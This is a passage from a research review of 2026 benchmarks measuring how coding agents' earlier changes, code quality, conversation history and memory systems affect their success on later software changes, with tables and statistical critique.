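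The effect of a prompt may also depend on the program. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares agents' changes to two software architectures under four sets of instructions. On eleven measures of structure, the size of the instructions' effect depended on the architecture. SlopCodeBench's erosion score, which captures only one aspect of structure, pointed in the opposite direction from the main result.

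Feedback on the code seems to control erosion better than general advice does. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports on the complexity of their own functions while they worked. On SlopCodeBench, they rewrote 87 to 94 percent of the flagged functions, and erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so it does not have to rise steadily.

However, the programs did not become more correct. Agents with combined feedback did 0 to 5.8 percentage points worse than agents that received only a reminder. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* suggests that SlopCodeBench programs may be too small for the benefits of simpler code to appear. The agents may also have split up large functions without improving the design, since that alone can bring the score to zero.

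### Checking whether a design suits the next change

A better test would check the design against the kind of change it has to support. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 21 small C++ repositories. Each comes with an ordinary request that the agent can meet with either a maintainable design or a tempting shortcut. Hidden tests check whether the program works, a second set of hidden checks looks for the shortcut, and the agent's code must pass both. Ten cases involve a single change, and eleven involve a series of changes, each building on the code from the previous one.

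The cases cover nine aspects of maintainability, including reuse of existing code, separation of responsibilities and control of dependencies between modules. In one case, the agent writes a function that adds two whole numbers, then has to add support for two kinds of decimal number and, after that, very large whole numbers. Of the 23 combinations of model and setup, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. The copies all work, but each new type requires another one, whereas a single generic function would handle every type. The erosion score is 0 either way, because each function is one line with no branches.

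In another case, the agent must add support for a short form of search filter, such as "status=open, priority=3", to a program that already reads and validates filters. A maintainable solution converts this text to the existing filter format and passes it to the existing validation code. The shortcut is to write a second set of validation rules, which someone must then keep consistent with the first. If those rules are in short, simple functions, the erosion score won't reflect the problem. No combination passed this case. SlopCodeBench's lead author described a similar habit in an interview with Snorkel AI. In one problem, the specification requires agents to reuse a calculation they wrote four checkpoints earlier, but they often write it again and get it wrong.

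The same approach would catch the shortcut in tally, using a check that the machine-readable output does not depend on the wording of the printed report. Writing such a check takes much more work than running a general formula, because the writer has to know what a good design looks like for that program.

On average, the 23 combinations passed 36.2 percent of the cases. The best two, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents, each passed 12 of 21. Dependency control was the hardest aspect, with 2 passes in 46 attempts. These models are now several generations old.

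Of the 308 failed attempts, 244 did not work properly or did not compile. The agents could read the code but not run anything, so they could not find and fix ordinary mistakes by testing. The other 64 passed every functional test and failed only the structural checks, which means that 27 percent of the 239 working attempts had taken a shortcut. That percentage is more relevant here, but it is uncertain because the paper's case-by-case table adds up to only 32 such attempts.

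Pass rates were 53.5 percent for single changes and 20.6 percent for series of changes. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents struggle to maintain a design over several changes. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the series may have been harder. Each combination also had only one attempt at each case.

Some structural checks may also reject good code. In one case, the agent must create a narrower view of some data, and the check looks for names that follow the repository's conventions, such as SortView. Zhu and colleagues argue that following these conventions is part of the task. But a sound design with a different name could fail, as correct patches did on the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified. The checks are also now public, so future models may learn to pass them without designing better programs.

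## How much harm comes from an agent's own earlier changes?

Tangled or repetitive code matters most if it makes the next change harder. To test this, an evaluator has to give the same agent the same change to make on different code. Three studies from 2026 did this, and two of them show that agents do clearly worse when their own earlier code contains an unfixed mistake. The evidence conflicts on whether agent-written code does any harm once it passes its tests.

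### Why one chain cannot show the harm

When an agent fails two steps in a row, the first failure may have caused the second, or both steps may be hard. A single run through the chain can't distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues' results on FeatureArc show how hard it is to isolate the harm from an agent's earlier changes. Agents made the next stage's new tests pass 70.2 percent of the time after a stage that passed, but only 22.6 percent of the time after one that failed. Some features are difficult at every stage, which could produce such a gap even if the earlier changes did no damage. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same stage of the same feature, some of which had passed the previous stage and some of which had failed it. The gap narrowed only slightly, to 72.6 against 29.0 percent. This comparison controls for the feature's difficulty, but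 the agents that had failed earlier may have been weaker.

Three language models also read the transcripts and judged that an earlier defect contributed to 72.9 percent of the failed later stages. A human reviewer checked 90 cases and agreed with the models on all of them. But an agent that failed partly because of an old defect might also have introduced a new one, so these labels don't measure how many stages it would have passed if the earlier code had been sound.

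A paired design like SWE-Maintain's measures this directly, because the agent attempts the same step from both developer history and agent history. Let Y_D be 1 if it succeeds from developer history and 0 if it fails, and let Y_A be the same for agent history. The paired difference is:

Δ = average of (Y_A − Y_D) over all pairs

A negative value is a cost. Pairs with the same result both times add nothing, so only the others matter:

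Δ = (pairs solved only from agent history − pairs solved only from developer history) / all pairs

Pan and colleagues ran 1,996 such pairs. The table counts a step as solved if its own tests and all earlier ones pass.

| | Solved from agent history | Not solved from agent history |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from developer history | 325 | 346 |
| Not solved from developer history | 66 | 1,259 |

The paired difference is (66 − 346) / 1,996 = −0.140, a cost of 14.0 percentage points.

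A single pair proves little, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time on identical code. The average reflects every difference between the two starting points. The agent's version may have a broken or missing feature or an awkward structure, but it may also contain something that helps with the next step.

### How SWE-Maintain makes the comparison fair

The 100 three-step chains in SWE-Maintain come mostly from small repositories, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. The median developer patch is also small, altering 17 lines in one file. The steps in a chain follow the order of the project's history but need not be consecutive commits. Of the 200 second and third steps, 145 extend, modify or depend on something from an earlier step, and the other 55 are unrelated to the earlier steps.

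The tests have to accept the developers' own code at every point, or an old test might fail through no fault of the agent. Pan and colleagues checked this by replaying the developers' patches. Call the starting code S₀, the code after each patch S₁, S₂ and S₃, and the tests for the three steps T₁, T₂ and T₃. They kept a chain only if:

- S₁ passes T₁
- S₂ passes T₁ and T₂
- S₃ passes T₁, T₂ and T₃

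If a later patch deliberately changed behaviour that an earlier test checked, that test was retired from then on. Only a handful of third steps required this change to the tests. The tests were also run repeatedly, and tasks with inconsistent results were dropped. So if a test from step 1 fails during an agent's run, the agent's code is the cause.

The developers wrote the hidden tests for 192 of the 300 steps. The commits behind the other 108 had no test that could distinguish a correct change from the old code, so Pan and colleagues wrote tests from the instruction without looking at the developers' patch.

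The experiments covered five coding systems, including OpenHands and Claude Code, each run with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every step began with a fresh conversation, so only the code carried over. One of the systems, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a patch and checking it, rather than exploring the repository freely.

Both attempts start from identical code at the first step of each chain, so any difference there is due to chance. The agent-history runs did 1.8 points better at that step, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0 to 3.7. Chance can therefore move the average by a point or two, and here it favoured the agent-history runs, which did worse at later steps.

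On the later steps, agents solved the new task about 46 percent of the time when building on the developers' earlier changes and 40 percent when building on their own. The paired difference was −5.6 points (−7.2 to −4.1). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own history, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. The average drop was 4.0 points at the second step and 7.2 at the third, where the agent was building on two of its own changes.

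The gap widens to 14.0 points (11.9 to 16.1) if all earlier tests must pass as well. By this stricter standard, agents solved 33.6 percent of the later steps when starting from developer history and 19.6 percent when starting from agent history. Even from developer history, which passes every earlier test at the start, agents broke something from an earlier step in about a quarter of the cases where they solved the new task.

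### Mistakes that nobody repaired

Pan and colleagues then asked whether the harm came from inherited test failures or from code debt, meaning code that works but is hard to build on. They split the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed all the tests from earlier steps. Differences are in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Solved with all earlier tests passing: developer history | Agent history | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
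|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) |
| Passes, and has not already solved the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) |

In 68 percent of the pairs, the agent began with code that already failed an earlier test. Only 1.9 percent of these attempts, about 26, ended with every test passing. The scoring rule explains much of the 21.9-point difference, because an agent that began with failing code could succeed only by repairing a fault that nobody had mentioned and that only hidden tests revealed. In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues found that agents missed the earlier error in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of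 those, so detection seems to be the bigger obstacle.

The new-task difference is more informative because it excludes old failures. Agents still lost 7.6 points on the new task when they started from failing code. These pairs account for about nine tenths of the total loss on new tasks (1,349 × 7.6 compared with 647 × 1.4).

In one example, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on python_unidiff, a library that reads files of code changes. It was first asked for a function that accepts the changes as text instead of as a file. It split the text into lines, lost the line endings and failed the hidden tests. It was then asked to make another part of the program accept text. The agent passed when it started from the developers' code, where it wrapped the text so that the program could read it like a file. But when it started from its own earlier code, it reused the faulty line-splitting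 and failed.

Not every inherited failure is a fault of this kind. In 28 percent of the failing starts, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so the code simply lacked a feature. In 38 percent, the code ran but gave wrong results. In another 26 percent, the tests used a name or a set of parameters that the agent's code didn't have. Some of the agent's choices in this last group may have been reasonable, because the tests use the developers' names and 137 of the 300 instructions restate short commit titles. Names don't explain the whole effect, though. When Pan and colleagues counted only starts that ran but gave wrong results, agents still lost 4.4 points on the new task (1.0 to 7.7).

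Agents showed no disadvantage from their own earlier changes when their code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues removed ten pairs in which the earlier change had already solved the next task and 18 that they could not check. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better when working from their own history (interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that this rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point, and that the problems agents leave behind are mainly failing tests.

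The half-point limit applies only to the stricter measure. When agents worked on their own code, they scored 1.1 points lower on the new task itself, and the interval includes a drop of as much as 3.8 points. They scored higher on the stricter measure because they broke fewer earlier tests. The split also can't show how well designed the failing code was. A hurried change may contain a mistake and also be hard to extend, and the 7.6-point drop would include the effects of both problems.

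Code that passes its tests can also cause failures later. In one chain from parse_crontab, the agent had to make a program work under Python 3, which no longer has the xrange function. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the places that the task used. Its version passed the tests for two steps. At the third step, 8 of 10 tests failed because code the developers had added relied on the shared definition, and the name was undefined in the agent's version. In ordinary use, whoever added that code to the agent's version would probably have noticed the problem at once.

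### Functions rewritten by an agent

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, created their pairs from existing snapshot benchmarks. Their method, CodeThread, adds an earlier step to each task:

1. It deletes the contents of certain functions in the project and keeps only their names and parameters.
2. A language model describes what the missing functions should do, and the agent writes them again from this description. A second copy of the project keeps the original human code.
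3. The agent's version stays in the study only if it passes all the task's pass-to-pass tests and still fails all its fail-to-pass tests.
4. The agent then tries to resolve the benchmark's original issue on both copies, with the same tests.

The condition in step 3 is needed because the human code still has the bug, or lacks the feature, that the issue describes. If the agent's rewrite already resolved the issue, there would be nothing left to test. The condition therefore removes poor rewrites and some unusually good ones. Patel and colleagues write that it keeps a large majority of tasks, but their full results include only 704 of the 1,377 tasks for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5.

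They tested four models with the SWE-agent harness. All four have results for the same 406 tasks, which add up as follows:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53%) | 191 (47%) | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46%) | 187 (46%) | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52%) | 173 (43%) | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53%) | 192 (47%) | −6.2 |

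Among benchmarks with enough tasks to give a reliable result, the largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 lost 12.5 points on another benchmark, FeatBench, but that is a difference of two tasks, because only 16 of the shared tasks come from FeatBench. On average, agents lost 8.2 points on refactoring tasks, which reorganise existing code, and 4.1 on bug fixes.

Patel and colleagues ran each condition once and give no confidence intervals for these differences, but they report 454 pairs in which the agent succeeded on only one of the two copies. In 64.3 percent of those, it succeeded on the human code. Chance alone would split such pairs about evenly. Across all 2,560 pairs in their full results, the success rate was about 5 points higher on the human code. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 3.5 to 6.7 points.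 The true interval is somewhat wider because the models attempted many of the same tasks.

To explain the harm, they took 405 of the pairs that ended differently and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several features changes the odds of an outcome, in this case that the human code won. Four of the features were static metrics, calculated without running the code, that compared the agent's rewrite with the human original. Two measured complexity and two measured size. None of the four predicted which side won, and their odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no effect.

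A change in how the rewritten code checked its inputs or handled errors was the only property that predicted the result. The odds ratio was 1.83, with an interval from 1.15 to 2.92. For example, if the human code would otherwise win 60 percent of the pairs whose two results differ, its odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 1.83 gives 2.75 to 1, or 73 percent.

In one case, the original function rejected a call with two lists, and the agent's version accepted it. No existing test covered this, but a test for the follow-on issue did, and it failed. In another, a C function returned zero to signal to its caller that an operation had failed. For certain errors, the agent's version printed a message and continued.

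A language model identified these changes, and a human reviewer confirmed its classification in 48 of 50 cases. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. Even so, changed checks and error handling explain only a small part of the harm. In 262 pairs, the human code did better and the agent's rewrite behaved differently from it, but the model traced the failing test to that difference in only 54 of them.

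### Does code that passes its tests still cause harm?

CodeThread shows a drop of about 5 points from an agent's own earlier changes when that code passes the existing tests, and SWE-Maintain shows no drop. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

| | SWE-Maintain, passing starts | CodeThread |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's earlier work | One or two small changes | Rewriting 3.5 functions on average |
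| Developers' version of the next change | 17 lines in one file (median) | 6.3 functions in 3.3 files (mean) |
| Models | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Pairs | 619 | 2,560 |
| Runs per condition | 1 | 1 |
| Selection | Agent's code passes all tests from earlier steps | Agent's code passes existing tests and has not resolved the issue |

Test coverage probably accounts for some of the conflict. Code can pass every existing test and still behave differently from the original, as the function that accepted two lists did. Some of the harm in CodeThread may come from inherited mistakes that no test caught rather than from code that is hard to work with. The starting code in SWE-Maintain could contain such mistakes too, even though it passes its tests, but a change of 17 lines leaves less room for them.

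Task size also seems to matter. The four models lost an average of 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the developers' fixes touch fewer than two functions on average, and 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the fixes touch nearly eleven. Most SWE-Maintain tasks resemble the smaller ones.

CodeThread may also favour human code for reasons unrelated to maintainability. People wrote the issues while using the human version, so the issues describe that version's faults. A model that has memorized the published fix could also apply it more easily to the code it was written for. Memorization is probably not the main cause, though, because the drop was smaller on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-bench Pro, even though OpenAI found that models had memorized many of the fixes in Verified.

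CodeThread tested older models, but their age can't fully explain why its results differ from SWE-Maintain's, because GPT-5 was one of them and lost nothing overall. Running each condition once adds noise but doesn't favour either side. SWE-Maintain's figure of +2.7 points is the closer match to CodeThread's measure, which also counts a task as failed if an old test breaks. The gap between that figure and CodeThread's average is nearly 8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task alone does reach −3.8 points, close to CodeThread's average, but it leaves out failures on old tests.

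Cuadron and Gupta provide a third comparison, with newer models and larger requests. Each agent attempted the same request on the developers' code and on its own code, which it had built by retrying each earlier request until it passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, success rates averaged about 1 percentage point lower on the agents' own code, with differences ranging from −3.6 to +0.8. The interval excluded zero for three models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which lost 3 to 4 points each. Because these agents succeed more than nine times in ten, a small drop in success can be a large relative increase in failures. Claude Opus 5 failed 5.2 percent of requests on the developers' code and 8.8 percent on its own.

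Undetected mistakes did far more damage. When an agent had failed its previous request and had not been told, it failed the next one 9 to 19 percentage points more often than it failed the same request on the developers' code. If the agent repaired the mistake first, it failed the next request no more often than on verified code. This suggests that the mistake itself caused the additional failures, although the mistakes agents manage to repair may also be milder.

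SWE-Maintain and the experiments of Cuadron and Gupta are therefore good evidence that unrepaired mistakes cause most of the harm. Neither shows that agents write code as maintainable as a developer's. Both restrict the comparison to tasks where the agent had succeeded at the earlier work, and SWE-Maintain covers only short chains of small changes. CodeThread supports a narrower claim, that an agent's rewrite can pass every existing test and still make the next change more likely to fail. It tests only one follow-on change per task, so it can't show whether this added risk grows over further changes. All three studies used agents for the later work, whereas *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a trial in which people extended the code.

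### Can static metrics predict the harm?

So far, there is little evidence that complexity or duplication predicts later failures. CodeThread's four metrics did not predict them, and in SlopCodeBench, erosion hardly correlated with success at the next checkpoint. A reliable predictor would let a team measure the code and fix it before the next request.

Pan and colleagues looked at six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None predicted the cases where an agent failed when building on its own code, which had passed the tests, but succeeded when building on the developers' code. But there were only 36 such cases, and the estimates are very imprecise. The interval for complexity ranges from a large reduction in the odds of harm to a fivefold increase, so this result doesn't show that complexity is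 harmless.

The clearest pattern was that when the earlier change had touched functions the next task also needed to modify, the agent was more likely to succeed only on its own code and used about 14 percent fewer tokens. But Pan and colleagues tested 24 relationships, and only four had intervals that excluded zero, where chance alone would produce about one.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence than these correlations. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made six pairs of repositories that differ in how clean the code is by having agents either degrade a clean project or tidy a messy one. Tests confirmed that the two repositories in each pair behaved the same. In one pair, SonarQube found 94 problems on the clean side and 2,825 on the messy side. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each side, for 660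 attempts in total.

The agent passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1 percent on messy code. On clean code, it used 7.1 percent fewer input tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34 percent less often. Results varied widely between tasks, and in 11 of the 27 tasks where the difference in cleanliness was relevant, the agent used more tokens on the clean code.

Two examples show why. In commons-bcel, a Java library, the tidied version replaced functions several hundred lines long with small named ones. The agent could search for the right place to edit, and it used 35 percent fewer input tokens. In another project, the tidying added helper functions around a central piece of logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent used 8 percent more.

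With pass rates above 90 percent, these tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference in success. The hidden tests also didn't check for damage to unrelated features. Both researchers work for SonarSource, the company that makes SonarQube, so their employer would have benefited more if clean code had raised the pass rate.

Weaker models seem to fail more often on messy code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to reorganise 5,000 short Python programs without changing what they do. They rated each program's quality from 1 to 10 using CodeHealth, a metric from CodeScene, where two of the four researchers work. Five medium-sized models broke the tests 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points more often on programs that scored below 9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code showed no significant difference, but they attempted only 1,000 of the programs,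 which makes a small effect harder to detect.

Even for the medium-sized models, CodeHealth poorly predicted which individual programs would break. Borg and colleagues combined it with program length and a measure of the model's uncertainty, and the result was still only slightly better than guessing. The programs came from coding competitions, where nobody expects to maintain the code.

Code health is again more consistently linked to cost. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had a team of five agents review and fix 465 pull requests that other agents had written. With each of three models, every extra CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens. The link disappeared when they controlled for file size. They think agents use more tokens on unhealthy code because it tends to be in long files,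 which the agents have to read. If so, it makes sense for a team that wants to save tokens to split up its long files, since raising the score without shortening them may not help.

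## Do longer histories and memories help or hurt?

When an agent starts version 5 of tally, its earlier code is in the repository, but some of what it learned is only in the conversation. The code shows that amounts may contain commas, while the conversation may also show that the developer's bank exports files that way, or that the agent tried a simpler method that failed. Pan and colleagues started a fresh conversation at every step, so they measured the harm from inherited code alone.

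Agents can carry information from earlier tasks forward in the conversation, in a summary or notes, or in a memory system, which stores short facts and lessons and retrieves those that seem relevant to a new task. Any of these can save the agent from repeating work, but they also give it more to read and can go out of date when the code changes.

In the experiments so far, keeping the conversation history has made little difference for most models. Stored memories help with some tasks and cause failures on others, with a small gain overall.

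### Keeping the conversation

ChainSWE, a set of 100 bug-fix chains that Jin and colleagues drew from existing benchmarks, is the most direct test of the conversation's effect. The patches in each chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. Jin and colleagues kept a chain only if one model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of its bugs when starting from the developers' code.

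Seven models attempted the chains with three methods of managing the conversation. The first keeps every message. The second summarises older messages once the conversation passes 50,000 tokens. The third uses sub-agents, separate model calls that read and edit files so that the contents stay out of the main conversation. The table shows the share of bugs fixed, averaged over the seven models.

| Conversation management | Correct earlier fixes, fresh conversation | Own code, fresh conversation | Own code, conversation kept |
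|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every message | 61.3% | 40.8% | 39.5% |
| Summarises older messages | 62.4% | 37.6% | 38.6% |
| Uses sub-agents | 53.2% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Average | 58.9% | 36.5% | 36.9% |

Keeping the conversation recovered less than half a point of the 22 that agents lost by building on their own code. The rates by position show the same pattern:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
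|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| Own code, fresh conversation | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |
| Own code, conversation kept | 55.4% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

GPT-5.5's success rate at position 3 rose from 28.2 to 37.8 percent when it kept the conversation, while the other six models gained almost nothing.

Jin and colleagues also looked at why later fixes failed for agents that kept every message within a task but started a new conversation for each bug. In 318 of 663 failures (48 percent), the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code, so they attribute these failures to the agent's earlier patches. Where they could trace the problem to a single file, the earlier patch had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

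In one chain from dataclasses-jsonschema, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to the second bug only by writing a script that reproduced it. It never changed the faulty file, and its patch for the third bug then failed. A transcript of the second task would help only if the agent read it and realised that the fix was missing. This may be why keeping the conversation helped most models so little.

### Problems with the ChainSWE comparison

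Before each attempt in the correct-code condition, the harness applied the developers' earlier fixes and the tests that came with them. Jin and colleagues don't say whether agents building on their own code also received those tests. If those agents didn't, they had less information about how the program should behave and fewer ways to notice a regression, so the missing tests could explain part of the 22-point drop. This doesn't affect the comparison between fresh and kept conversations, since both start from the agent's own code.

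The size of the drop is also uncertain because the published figures conflict. The success rates by position imply that agents that kept every message fixed about 440 fewer bugs at positions 2 and 3 when they started from their own code than when they started from correct code. They must therefore have fixed at least that many bugs only when starting from correct code, but the failure analysis counts 318. In the breakdown by source benchmark, weighted by the number of chains, success falls from about 57 percent with correct code to 49.5 percent with the agents' own code, a drop of 7.5 points instead of 22.

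All of these figures show some harm from inherited code, but the steep decline by position needs confirmation. Jin and colleagues also report no repeat runs, so chance could account for some of the cases behind the 48 percent figure.

The finding about conversations holds up better. In the breakdown by source, agents fixed 48.8 percent of bugs with the conversation kept, within one percentage point of their rate with a new conversation.

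### Summaries and long inputs

Jin and colleagues conclude that success falls less when agents keep the raw history than when they use summaries or sub-agents. Relative to the correct-code condition, success fell by 33 percent when agents kept every message, 40 percent when they summarised and 41 percent when they used sub-agents.

These figures come from runs that started a fresh conversation for each bug. When agents carried the conversation from one bug to the next, which is when a summary should matter most, raw history led by less than one point. The sub-agents' low scores come largely from two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, which did much worse with sub-agents even on correct code.

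The conversations were also short compared with the 200,000 to one million tokens these models accept. When every message was kept, the longest input in a chain averaged about 64,000 tokens, versus 48,000 when each bug had a fresh conversation. ChainSWE therefore can't show what happens when an agent's conversation history covers weeks of work.

Tests outside programming suggest that much longer inputs hurt performance. *ATLAS* (2026) compares 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most lose accuracy gradually up to 128,000 tokens, and beyond that some decline much more sharply than others. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which also covers 26 models at these lengths, the median loss between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 points, but one model lost nothing. *CORVUS* (2026) cites an experiment in which longer inputs lowered performance even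 when the model retrieved the right information, so overlooking information isn't the only cause.

Shortening the history isn't a reliable remedy. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes general-purpose agents that carried out 2 to 32 dependent operations with a natural, compressed or artificially lengthened context. The results give a slope for the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of the number of operations changed it as follows:

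- natural context: −0.44, which multiplies the odds by 0.64
- compressed context: −0.69, which multiplies the odds by 0.50
- lengthened context: −0.40, which multiplies the odds by 0.67

Compression made the decline steeper. Extra text lowered success overall but did not significantly change how steeply it declined. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the context. As with whole-chain solve rates, some of that decline would occur even if the agent were equally reliable at every step.

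Long conversations can also anchor a model to its earlier answers. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al.) found that models rely too much on what they said before and fail to revise their assumptions when new information arrives.

### Working out which requirements still apply

Some requirements exist only in old messages. Suppose tally's developer wrote in March that the program must never round an amount. An agent that takes over in June has to find that message and decide whether it still applies, because a later request may have overridden it. Some requests in EvoCode-Bench explicitly override earlier ones.

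*Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReqMemBench, a benchmark for this situation. It uses message histories from 44 real projects that produced software, documents or circuit board designs, with 18 to 1,075 messages in each history. For 37 requests from seven of the projects, the agent receives the history, the new request and the project as it stood then. A delivery is complete if the project builds, the requested change works, and the earlier requirements that still apply are intact.

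Six combinations of model and harness, including GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, attempted each request once, for 222 attempts in each condition.

| What the agent received | Project builds | Requested change works | Earlier requirements intact | Complete delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history and the request | 58.6% | 6.3% | 51.4% | 4.95% |
| Relevant messages and the request | 47.3% | 3.2% | 40.5% | 2.70% |
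| Correct requirements before the request, and the request | 60.4% | 5.0% | 54.1% | 4.50% |
| Correct requirements after the request | 96.4% | 9.0% | 91.0% | 8.11% |

In the last row, agents were given the right requirements, which separates understanding the requirements from carrying them out. Complete deliveries rose only from 11 to 18 out of 222, so nearly all the other failures had a cause other than misunderstanding the requirements.

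The agents were also poor at reconstructing the requirements. In a separate test without access to the project files, they had to write out the requirements that would apply after each of 312 requests. No agent got a single case completely right. One wrong detail was enough to make an answer wrong, but some omissions were serious. For example, a client asked to move the battery connector to the back of a circuit board. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the board's eight mounting holes among the existing requirements but left them out of the updated list, although the client hadn't withdrawn them.

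History length does not seem to be the main obstacle. Keeping only the messages relevant to the request cut the average history from 187 messages to 9, and agents completed slightly fewer deliveries. The difference is only five attempts, and the cut may also have removed useful background.

Wang and colleagues take the high build and regression rates in the last row as a sign that correct requirements help agents see what should stay the same. Another explanation is that every starting project already passes both checks, so an agent that returned it unchanged would pass them too. Claude Sonnet 5 scored as such an agent would, with 100 percent on builds, 100 percent on earlier requirements and 0 percent on the requested change.

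The agents in that condition also received a structured list of final requirements instead of the client's message, so they had to work out which items were new. All six combinations failed more than four fifths of the requested changes even with the correct requirements, which may be because the tests require details that the requirements leave out, as some tests in SWE-bench Verified did. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents struggle to take over these projects, but weaker evidence about why.

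### Does a stored lesson help?

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* counts a stored lesson as an improvement only if the agent uses it in later work and does better than the same agent without it. Storing the lesson that tally's amounts contain commas, for example, wouldn't count by itself. The outcome of the original task is a poor guide to whether a lesson will help, because an agent can store an overgeneralised lesson after a successful fix or a useful diagnosis after a failed attempt.

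*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through up to 35 earlier tasks from a repository while a memory system stored what it learned. The store was then frozen, and the agent attempted a task from SWE-bench Verified three times. Each attempt started from the developers' code, so any effect came from the memories and not from code the agent had written earlier.

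The researchers tested five memory systems on 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three trial runs, and on 50 tasks that it had solved in at least two. The table gives the average success rate over the five systems.

| Tasks | No memory | Memories of related work | Memories of related and unrelated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually failed | 35.3% | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| Usually solved | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.5% |

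If the 50 tasks are representative of all 211 that the agent usually solved, memory would add about 2 points across the whole set with only related work, and about 1 point when unrelated work is mixed in, which is closer to real projects.

The 35.3 percent in the table shows why the comparison needs a fresh run without memory. The researchers chose those 133 tasks because the agent usually failed them, yet it solved more than a third on new attempts without memory. A team that gave its agent a memory, retried its old failures and counted the successes would have credited the memory even for tasks the agent could have solved without it.

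The small average also masks larger gains and losses. On tasks that the agent usually failed, each system turned 10 to 13 percent of attempts from failures into successes and 5 to 10 percent from successes into failures. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts of failures on tasks that the agent always solved without memory, and found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program, sometimes after finding the right file.

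With full transcripts of its earlier work instead of stored memories, the agent succeeded about as often but needed about a third fewer steps, perhaps because the transcripts include failed attempts and test results that memory systems leave out. However, the input was much larger. On tasks it usually failed, the agent read 16 to 33 million tokens per task, compared with 6.5 million without any history.

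SWE-Bench-CL (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tests whether agents reuse experience from a sequence of tasks. It keeps the tasks in chronological order but, as Chen and colleagues point out, doesn't account for whether an earlier task is relevant to the current one. If memory doesn't help on such a benchmark, the agent may have failed to use its experience, or the earlier tasks may have offered nothing useful.

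### Remembering what changed

Most memory systems keep only the latest version of a fact, which causes trouble if the old version still applies somewhere. Suppose tally's output format changes in version 5, but some users stay on version 4. A memory that holds only the new format will mislead an agent fixing a bug for those users.

In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose EvoMem, which keeps a history of changes to the agent's memory, much as git does for code. Each entry holds the old and new content, the reason for the change and the evidence. The agent normally uses the latest memory and looks up old entries when a task seems to need them.

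EvoMem was tested on 50 chains of 5 to 15 changes from 12 software projects. After every step, the harness replaces the agent's code with the developers' own version, so the agent's mistakes don't carry over to the next step. Averaged over eight models, EvoMem raised the share of steps solved from 27.9 to 28.3 percent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each did more than 2 points worse with it. The share of each chain completed before the first failure rose from 10.0 to 12.1 percent.

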